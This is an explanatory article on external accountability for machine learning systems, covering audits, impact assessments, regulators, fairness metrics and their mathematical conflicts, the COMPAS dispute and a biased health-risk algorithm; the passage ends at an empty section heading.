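# External accountability for machine learning systems: audits, impact assessments, regulators and affected people

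## What it means to hold a machine learning system accountable from outside

Machine learning systems find patterns in past examples and use them to score, sort or label new cases. Employers use them to rank job applicants, lenders to judge borrowers, and public agencies to select benefit claims for review. The organisations that build or use these systems often test them for unequal treatment of groups, such as women and men, and some publish the results. External accountability covers the ways people outside those organisations can check the systems themselves and bring about consequences when the results are bad. Journalists and academics run their own tests, legislatures require audits and impact assessments, regulators investigate, and people affected by the systems complain, sue and campaign.

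### An ordinary system and its parties

Recruitment software is a typical case. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 employers about it. They mostly used the software early in hiring, before an applicant had dealt with a person. It scored CVs and written answers, graded interview transcripts, or rated applicants' fit for a job from how they played a computer game. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* from the same work gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles.

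Suppose such a company buys a tool that scores every applicant, and its recruiters read only the 500 highest-scoring applications. The *developer* is the organisation that built the tool, typically by training a model on records of earlier applicants or employees. The *deployer* is the employer that uses it. The *affected people* are the 10,000 applicants, 9,500 of whom will not have their applications read because of a score they will probably never see. A *regulator* is a public body with legal powers over some part of this process. In the UK, the ICO regulates the use of applicants' personal information, while others enforce discrimination law.

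Each of these parties has only part of the information. The developer knows the model but may never learn who was hired, the employer often cannot look inside the model, and an applicant knows only about their own rejection. Many of the employers who spoke to the ICO had not fully assessed whether their process was fair or whether its outcomes showed bias, and only a few reviewed outcomes regularly and made sure that the developer had tested the tool. Applicants could tell that software was involved because they were using it, but employers often gave them only general information about it or referred them to another company's privacy policy.

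It can even be unclear who makes a decision. Many employers assumed that their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably leaving the decisions to the software. In *When the computer says no*, the law firm Blake Morgan explains that a manager who shortlists candidates simply by taking the highest scorers has no meaningful involvement in the decision. By that standard, no person made the decisions about the 9,500.

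### Actor, forum and consequences

People use the word "accountability" loosely, often as praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, called it "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against" and tried to define it narrowly enough to check. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), about the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Researchers who study algorithms have widely adopted this definition. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) uses it to analyse 43 disputes over AI systems.

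In the hiring example, the employer could be the actor and the forum could be a court that hears a rejected applicant's discrimination claim. The employer has to produce records showing whom the tool scored and how. The judge and the applicant's lawyer can ask, for example, why applicants over fifty did worse, and they can challenge the answer. The judge then rules, and the employer may have to pay damages.

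Scholars disagree about whether that last step is essential. Some hold that reporting, explaining and debating are enough. Bovens disagreed, because without the possibility of a sanction the actor is only providing information. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same scheme to AI and also holds that there is no accountability without sanction. But Bovens counts a ruined reputation as a consequence, and he does not require the forum to impose the consequence itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, can usually expose a failing but cannot enforce a remedy, so they rely on parliament to apply pressure. This matters for machine learning because much of the outside scrutiny comes from people with no power to punish anyone. A journalist who tests a hiring tool cannot fine its developer, but customers can leave in response to the findings.

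Transparency and consultation alone do not meet the definition of accountability. An organisation can publish a great deal without anyone in particular examining it, and consultation gives people a say beforehand but involves no judgement or consequences afterwards. Control is broader than accountability, because an order or a subsidy can steer an organisation that never has to explain itself.

Suppose a developer tests its own hiring model with a *fairness metric*, a number that compares a system's outcomes or errors between groups. It finds that the model shortlists women much less often than men, and files the result. The developer may well fix the problem, but nobody outside has yet held it to account. No outsider had a right to see the result or question the choice of metric and data, and the company faced no consequences for what it found. Posting a favourable summary on its website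 would add only limited accountability, because the company would still choose what to post and could ignore follow-up questions.

There may be real accountability inside the company, but the applicants have no part in it. The testers report to a manager who can question their work and reward or punish them for it, and Kun counts a manager's review of AI developers as a forum. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a praiseworthy quality of an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. A company that tests its models conscientiously may have plenty of the virtue, but the mechanism requires someone else who can call the company to account.

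Bovens mainly had parliaments, courts, auditors and professional bodies in mind as the forum to which an actor answers, and doubted whether panels of citizens and interest groups had enough power to qualify. Writers on algorithms have given affected people a larger role. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside the actor and the regulator, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. Pi and colleagues treat people as a forum once those people make explicit demands of a company or agency. That is generous by Bovens's definition, which requires the actor to feel obliged to answer. The organisations in their cases often denied responsibility, played down the harm or stalled, and many plainly felt no such obligation.

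Forums also have trouble finding the right actor. Bovens discusses this as the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. When an employer buys a hiring tool from a developer, the people involved are spread across at least two organisations. The employer can blame the developer's model, and the developer can blame the employer's decision to read only 500 applications.

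### Who carries out an audit

An audit is one way to get a forum the information it needs. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), an international standard, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it against set criteria. The criteria matter as much as the evidence, because nobody can audit a hiring tool for "fairness" until someone has defined it as a requirement, such as shortlisting women at no less than 80% of the rate for men.

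*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's ties to the organisation being examined. The organisation's own staff carry out a *first-party audit*, a contractor carries out a *second-party audit*, and an auditor with no contract with the organisation carries out a *third-party audit*.

Hiring provides examples of the first two. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case made headlines in 2018, but companies seldom disclose what their first-party audits find. Pymetrics, which sells candidate screening, engaged the researchers Wilson and Mislove to examine its code and test how it performed on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, another screening company, by reviewing documents and interviewing people inside and outside the company.

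Both of these second-party audits led to disputes over how the companies had presented them. Many researchers signed an open letter objecting that pymetrics had marketed its study as a "third-party audit", although the company had funded it and several of its employees were co-authors. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's results while keeping the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Third-party audits come from outsiders such as the news organisation ProPublica, which in 2016 analysed COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

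The pymetrics dispute was partly about terminology, which is inconsistent. ISO calls an audit first-party if it is performed on the organisation's behalf, second-party if it is performed by customers or others with an interest in the organisation, and third-party if it is performed by independent certifiers or public authorities. ORCAA's work for HireVue is therefore a second-party audit in the AI literature but a first-party audit in the international standard. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) add in *Outsider Oversight* that, by convention, investigations by journalists and academics do not count as audits at all, even though they have exposed some of the worst failures. This confusion helps anyone who wants to sound independent. It is safer to check who hired the auditor than to rely on the label. An auditor hired by the company is second-party in the AI literature's sense, even if the company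 uses another term.

### Audits, impact assessments and regulation

An *impact assessment* examines whom a system might harm, how, and what to do about it, preferably before anyone uses the system, whereas an audit checks whether the evidence meets a criterion. The algorithmic version dates from a 2018 proposal by Reisman and colleagues, who, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), modelled it on environmental assessment. An audit of the hiring tool could show that men and women reach the shortlist at similar rates, while an assessment might find that a timed computer game excludes applicants with impaired movement, whom nobody had thought to count.

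Impact assessments are broad, but they have looser rules than most audits, and Raji and colleagues point out that the organisation under assessment usually does the assessing. Canada requires its federal agencies to complete an impact assessment for automated decision systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, notes that the effect of such assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how agencies put them into practice.

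*Examining the Black Box* (Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, 2020) found that people used "audit" and "impact assessment" to describe four different practices. Some used "audit" for a narrow test for bias, and others for a check of whether a whole system, including its documentation and context, followed the rules. Some used "impact assessment" for a forecast made before launch, and others for a study of effects afterward. The differences matter because a bias test may show that a hiring system treats men and women equally without showing how it treats disabled applicants or whether it picks good employees.

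*Regulation* means binding power. A regulator may be able to demand records, order an audit, require changes or impose a fine, whereas an auditor or assessor without that authority can only report. The categories overlap, since a law can make an audit or assessment compulsory. However, the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that "audit" in such a law could mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data.

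Regulators do not always use their powers. The ICO says its recruitment findings came from voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation", and it named no employers. Enforcement can also fail. The facial recognition company Clearview AI did not comply with fines under EU data protection law, which Pi and colleagues attribute to the company having no establishment or assets in the EU.

### From company principles to outside scrutiny

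Calls for outside testing are about a decade old. A 2016 White House report on big data, quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, urged the development of algorithmic auditing and "external testing". ProPublica's COMPAS investigation came out the same year. In the following years, technology companies wrote ethics principles, set up in-house fairness teams and released *fairness toolkits*, software that computes fairness metrics and offers ways to change a model to improve them.

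The companies had chosen the principles themselves, and applying them was harder than writing them. Costanza-Chock and colleagues cite 2019 interviews in which people on commercial product teams said that tools for assessing bias rarely fitted the problems they faced. Meanwhile, work by outsiders was getting results, including *Gender Shades*, a 2018 test of commercial face-analysis software. Raji and colleagues credit third parties with successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, voluntary moratoriums and the withdrawal or redesign of deployed algorithms.

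In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI included auditability and access to redress in its ethics guidelines. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) trace the EU AI Act back to those guidelines. The Act came into force in August 2024 and requires risk management, technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring. New York City passed an audit requirement for hiring tools in 2021.

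The shift from insiders to outsiders was only partial. Company fairness teams multiplied during the same years, and Raji and colleagues complained in 2022 that most proposals for algorithmic audits still centred on ones that companies would commission, pay for and control. A law that requires audits can therefore leave the company in charge of nearly every part of them.

### Three questions for any mechanism

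Bovens's definition suggests what to ask about each of these arrangements, whatever its name.

Examiners differ in how much of a system they can see. The developer's own testers can inspect the model and its training data, while a journalist may have only the scores the model returns for a batch of invented applications. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the usual trade-off, in which external audit "adds independence and loses access".

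The company under examination may control the examination by picking the criterion, paying for the work and deciding what to publish. ORCAA's auditors could assess HireVue's documents and interview its staff, but HireVue kept the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

A bad finding may lead to a fine, a lawsuit, a loss of customers, a quiet repair or nothing at all, even when the auditor has full access and complete independence. If such an auditor proves that the hiring tool marked down older applicants, but nobody has to act on the report, the 9,500 people are no better off.

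## What fairness metrics compute and why they conflict

Anyone who audits a system for unequal treatment of groups first has to decide what to count. Auditors usually start with a table of the system's right and wrong predictions for each group, and most fairness metrics are simple fractions calculated from that table.

### Fractions from one table

Suppose a benefits office uses a tool to flag claims that may contain an overpayment, and officials investigate the flagged claims. To test the tool, the office checks 1,000 claims from group A and 1,000 from group B by hand, and finds overpayments in 500 of group A's claims and 200 of group B's. The groups' *base rates*, the shares of claims that truly have the outcome the tool predicts, are therefore 50% and 20%.

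| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid, flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Overpaid, not flagged (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Correct, flagged (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Correct, not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the tool flags, here 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of correct claims that the tool flags, which is 100 out of 500 (20%) in group A and 40 out of 800 (5%) in group B. The *false negative rate* (FNR), or miss rate, is the share of overpaid claims that the tool fails to flag, which is 20% in both groups. *Precision*, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged claims that are overpaid, which is 80% in both groups.

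Flagged claims are therefore equally likely to contain an overpayment in either group. But among claimants whose claims are correct, those in group A are four times as likely to face an investigation as those in group B.

Many tools produce a score instead of a flag. A score is *calibrated* if it matches the actual rate of the outcome in each group. For example, about 70% of the claims scored at 70% should contain an overpayment, both in group A and in group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome in both groups. This definition also works for scores that are not probabilities, such as a rating from 1 to 10.

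### The four-fifths rule

The best-known use of the selection rate is in US employment law. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the *four-fifths rule*, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure has an adverse impact. The rule comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). If the tool in the table were choosing applicants to interview, its impact ratio would be 20% divided by 50%, or 0.4, far below 0.8.

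Under the guidelines, an employer with a low ratio can still defend the procedure with evidence that it predicts job performance. The 0.8 threshold is not strict either. The guidelines allow smaller differences to count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones to be excused if they rest on small numbers. A ratio of 0.5 could easily be due to chance if an employer hires two of five men and one of five women, whereas chance could not explain a ratio of 0.84 if it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women. In the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) objects that fixed thresholds raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size.

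The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a tool flags 2% of one group for investigation and 1% of another. The ratio of the flagging rates is 0.5, but the ratio of the rates at which people are not flagged is 98% to 99%, or 0.99. An agency could make the tool look fairer by publishing only the second ratio.

In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that nearly every hiring process affects some group unequally, so liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid statistical gaps. On this view, a gap matters only as evidence that the employer probably meant to discriminate. A 2025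 executive order had already led both agencies to stop enforcing the law on the basis of unequal effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

The EEOC has also moved to withdraw its part of the guidelines. National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. But the DOJ opinion did not change the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue over unequal effects, as an employment lawyer said in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The impact ratio is also used outside federal law, notably in New York City's audit rule for hiring tools.

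### From metrics to criteria

A metric becomes a fairness criterion when someone requires it to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates. The benefits tool fails it because its selection rates are 50% and 20%. *Equalised odds* requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The tool fails that too, because its false positive rates are 20% and 5%. *Predictive parity* requires equal precision, and the tool passes.

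Each metric has a reasonable justification. Demographic parity makes sense when the aim is to share out places in proportion, and Chouldechova considers it well suited to jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Equalised odds addresses the concern of a claimant who has done nothing wrong and wants to know why the tool flags so many people like them. Predictive parity matters to the official, who needs a flag to mean the same thing for both groups and would otherwise have a reason to treat flagged people from each group differently.

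Some definitions of fairness do not use group totals. *Individual fairness* requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so two claimants with the same income, household and record should get about the same score. Somebody still has to decide which similarities are relevant, and disputes are often entirely about that choice. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to the other group. Testing this requires a causal model, because a person of another race or sex might also have had different schooling, work or housing. Changing one entry on the form does not account for those differences, and a table of outcomes is not enough to build the model.

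### Why the group criteria collide

It would be natural to blame the benefits tool's uneven false positive rates on a badly built model and to ask the developer to repair it. The repair is impossible without giving up something else. Chouldechova shows this with an identity that holds for any table of this kind, where *p* is the base rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting claims. The tool flags a share (1 − FNR) of the overpaid claims. For each overpaid claim it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV correct ones, so at a precision of 80% it flags one correct claim for every four overpaid ones. The false positive rate is the number of correct claims flagged divided by the total number of correct claims, so the identity includes the ratio of overpaid to correct claims in the group, which is p/(1 − p).

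For group A, that ratio is 1, so the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B, the ratio is 200 to 800, or 0.25, so the rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Once the office has fixed the precision and the miss rate, the developer cannot change a group's false positive rate, because the base rate determines it. Leaving aside a tool that catches nobody, predictive parity and equalised odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false accusations.

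To equalise the false positive rates, the office could keep the precision at 80% and lower group A's rate to 5%. The tool could then flag only 125 people in group A and would catch 100 of the 500 overpaid claims, so the miss rate would rise from 20% to 80%. Alternatively, the office could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% and leave the miss rates unchanged. The tool would then flag 160 correct claims in group B, up from 40, and only half of the claims it flagged in that group would be overpaid. This would satisfy equalised odds, but it would put 120 more people with correct claims under investigation without helping anyone in group A.

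Demographic parity doesn't solve the problem here either. Group B has only 200 overpaid claims, so to flag 500 people in each group, the tool would have to flag at least 300 correct claims in group B.

Fairness conditions for risk scores can also conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not have it. The paper proves that a scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

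Suppose the office replaces its tool with one that scores every claim at either 80% or 5%. In group A, 600 claims get the high score, and 480 of them contain an overpayment; 400 get the low score, and 20 of them do. In group B, 200 claims get the high score, and 160 of them contain an overpayment; 800 get the low score, and 40 of them do. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but correct claims average 23% in group A and about 9% in group B, and overpaid claims average 77% in group A and 65% in group B.

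Calibration requires the scores in a group to add up to the number of overpaid claims in that group. If the overpaid claims average less than 100%, the scores of the correct claims must make up the difference. Group A has more overpaid claims and fewer correct ones, so if overpaid claims have the same average score in both groups, correct claims must have a higher average score in group A. Both averages can be equal across the groups only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same mix of claims.

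The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, it applies to a panel of human officials as much as to software, so abandoning the software does not remove the conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a Northpointe product that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the tool was biased against black defendants.

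ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, which produced errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores attracted more interest from supervision agencies.

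For the people with two years of follow-up, the results for the two largest groups were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
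| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to be rated low risk.

Northpointe replied in a 37-page critique that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates, inflated the false positives by lumping medium scores with high ones, and looked at the wrong kind of error. The company wanted to measure how often a given rating proved correct. By that measure COMPAS did about equally well for both groups, at 63% and 59%. Other critics made a similar argument based on calibration, and Chouldechova confirmed from the same data that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the cut-offs in dispute.

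In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica had a good answer on the cut-off. When it counted only high scores, the disparity in false positives grew from twofold to threefold. On base rates, it cited a regression in which black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later reoffending. How much weight this result deserves depends on whether the regression handles those other factors correctly.

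ProPublica's remaining argument was weaker. It calculated likelihood ratios, which compare how often reoffenders and non-reoffenders get a higher-risk rating, and found 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. It concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants. A likelihood ratio only measures how far a rating should move an estimate from the group's base rate, and white defendants had a lower base rate.

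Both sides had nevertheless done their main calculation correctly. ProPublica divided the number of false positives by the number of defendants who did not reoffend, and Northpointe divided the number of true positives by the number rated higher risk. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates this different, a tool that is equally precise for both groups must have unequal false positive rates, unequal miss rates or both, unless it produces no false positives. The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much the base rates contribute to the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had had a precision of 61% and a miss rate of 37% in both groups, the values ProPublica found for all defendants together, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and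 23%.

The exact figures may be inaccurate, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year data sets. But the metrics would still conflict with corrected figures, as long as the base rates differ.

### Ways around the theorems

The theorems concern exact equality, which nobody achieves with real data and few people demand. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a system that comes close to meeting all three conditions must have nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. How much deviation to accept is a practical question, and a small amount often helps. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that relaxing the criteria slightly opens up a large set of models that satisfy several of them at once.

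Suppose that group B's base rate in the benefits tool example were 45% instead of 20%, with precision and miss rates unchanged. The false positive rates would be 20% for group A and about 16% for group B, and the selection rates would be 50% and 45%. If gaps of up to five percentage points were allowed, the tool would satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that greater accuracy also reduces the total unfairness that a system has to distribute among the competing criteria. With the original base rates of 50% and 20%, raising precision to 95% and cutting the miss rate to 5% would lower the false positive rates to 5% in group A and 1.25% in group B. The gap between them would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than four. However, a person with a correct claim in group A would still be four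 times as likely to be investigated as one in group B, because that ratio depends only on the base rates. Whether an auditor finds an improvement therefore depends on whether they measure the difference between the rates or their ratio.

Developers can also search for a good compromise directly. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjust a model's outputs after training to satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity as nearly as possible. In their experiments, this improved fairness on the different definitions at once, with little loss of performance. This is useful evidence that the impossibility theorems don't by themselves excuse a developer whose model fails one criterion. Developers usually still have some choice, and an outsider can reasonably ask whether they looked for a better compromise.

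Another approach is to apply different criteria to different parts of the system. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the scores to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions based on them to have equal error rates. They work out when scores that meet both requirements exist. The official gets a score that means the same thing in both groups, and claimants in the two groups face the same risk of a wrong decision. But the identity still applies to the decisions, so if the base rates differ and some flags are wrong, a flag will be more reliable in one group than in the other.

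Base rates may not be fixed, according to the same 2026 paper, because people may respond to the rule used to judge them. For instance, they may check their claims more carefully if they expect an investigation. The paper proves that a designer who takes this into account can achieve equal error rates and predictive parity together, even when the groups face different costs. In theory this avoids the conflict, because behaviour can change the base rates that cause it. But a benefits office would have to know how claimants will react, which is a demanding requirement.

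The theorems also assume a yes-or-no outcome. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* finds that they do not necessarily hold when a model predicts a quantity, such as the size of an overpayment, although similar trade-offs still arise under some conditions.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair, so adding more metrics to an audit cannot settle the question. Approximate fairness is still possible, according to the paper. Developers can partly remove information about group membership from the data a model uses and still keep enough to make useful predictions.

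### Which errors matter, and to whom

Even where compromise is possible, someone has to decide how large each gap may be, and that depends on what happens to people after the prediction. In the benefits office, a false positive puts a person with a correct claim under investigation, whereas a false negative costs public money and leaves the claimant untouched. A claimant will therefore care most about the false positive rate. If the same table described a tool for choosing applicants to interview, a false positive would give a weak candidate a chance, and a false negative would turn away a good one, so applicants would care most about the false negative rate.

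Chouldechova calculates the effect of unequal false positive rates under a simple policy that gives everyone rated high-risk a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a higher-risk COMPAS rating had meant 30 extra days in jail, black defendants who did not reoffend would have spent about six more days there on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. In that case a high rating may be a benefit, so the people with reason to complain are those the tool wrongly rates as low-risk.

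No formula can determine how to weigh six days in jail against a crime that a release made possible, or how much of either harm one group should bear. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a criterion, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A legislature, a court or an agency can choose a criterion openly and defend it, but often the developer makes the choice by deciding which metric to report.

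When base rates differ, a company can often find a respectable fairness criterion that its product meets and truthfully advertise the result, as Northpointe could with predictive parity. An outsider who receives only that favourable percentage cannot work out the other metrics. With each group's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, anyone can calculate every group metric for the tool's flags, including those the company did not report.

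## What a good fairness score leaves unproved

Developers usually calculate these fractions with free fairness toolkits, which do the arithmetic reliably. But a system can score well on every metric in a toolkit and still treat one group badly, because the scores depend on the data the user entered and which results the user chose to report.

### What the toolkits do

A fairness toolkit needs a table with one row per person, giving the system's prediction, the true outcome and the person's group. It returns selection rates, error rates and other metrics for each group, with the gaps between groups. IBM's AI Fairness 360 can calculate more than 70 metrics, as Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues note in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). Fairlearn, another popular package, began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project. It includes a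 guide to choosing metrics. Aequitas, which began at the University of Chicago, is mainly for auditing finished models.

Toolkits usually also offer ways to reduce a gap. *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) sorts these methods by when they act. A developer can alter the training data, for instance by giving some examples more weight, or change the training itself to penalize unequal results. The developer can also leave the model alone and adjust its outputs, perhaps by giving each group its own cut-off.

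*AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced IBM's fairness toolkit, acknowledges that the toolkit's metrics "do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". IBM advises using the toolkit only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes.

Language models only sometimes fit this format. When one screens job applications, its verdicts fill the same table, and Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, treat such uses as ordinary classification. But they point out that the number of possible test cases grows exponentially with input size, which is a serious problem for free text or video. A common shortcut is to change only the name on a CV and see whether the verdict changes. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, describe a similar experiment with invented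 patients and warn that it can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. When a language model writes a reference or gives careers advice, there is no yes or no to count, so the tester first has to decide how to score the text.

Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn for the first time. Each had built a model from about 650 Portuguese school records to decide which pupils needed tutoring. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. This often fails because the remaining data can reveal the group. An address, for instance, may be a good guide to race. None of the seven considered whether other features might act as stand-ins.

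The toolkits also influenced what people chose to predict. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, and five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. A school deciding how much tutoring to give each pupil might have preferred a predicted grade.

These were beginners with about an hour, and an experienced team might do better. But the accompanying survey suggests that ordinary work is rushed too. Of 24 respondents, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with one.

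A toolkit's existence is also weak evidence that developers use it. Voria and colleagues surveyed software practitioners and found that adoption depended mainly on habit and on whether people expected the toolkit to work. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of fairness projects become inactive within three years. The best-maintained ones tended to have backing from a company or another non-academic organisation.

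### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used commercial algorithm that calculated these scores without using race. They obtained scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the hospital's programme, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th for it.

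The algorithm actually predicted the cost of each patient's care, about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who ran a toolkit with cost as the true outcome would have found the scores well calibrated by race.

The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients with the same number of conditions as white patients cost about $1,800 less a year. The researchers suggest several reasons, including barriers to care and lower trust in the health system. A model that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate how much help Black patients needed.

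To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is a benchmark rather than a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which a hospital cannot know in advance.

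Their other experiment is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. They trained new models on the same hospital's data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

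The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the measured bias by 84%.

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) conclude from this case that an audit can certify an unequal policy if it begins after someone has chosen the objective. They want auditors to establish who chose it, what alternatives they considered and why any stand-in, such as cost, represents the real goal. A developer could answer those questions in a few pages, and in this case the answers would have been more useful than another calibration test.

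Still, exposing the problem required a metric. No patient could have noticed it, and doctors who saw the scores alongside the medical records corrected little of it. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors, argues more generally that algorithms can be easier to examine than human decisions. An official who turns someone down may not know or admit the real reason. Investigators can rerun an algorithm with a changed input and inspect its target and training data. This is a strong argument for measuring, but it depends on the developer keeping records and letting investigators see them.

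### Records shaped by earlier decisions

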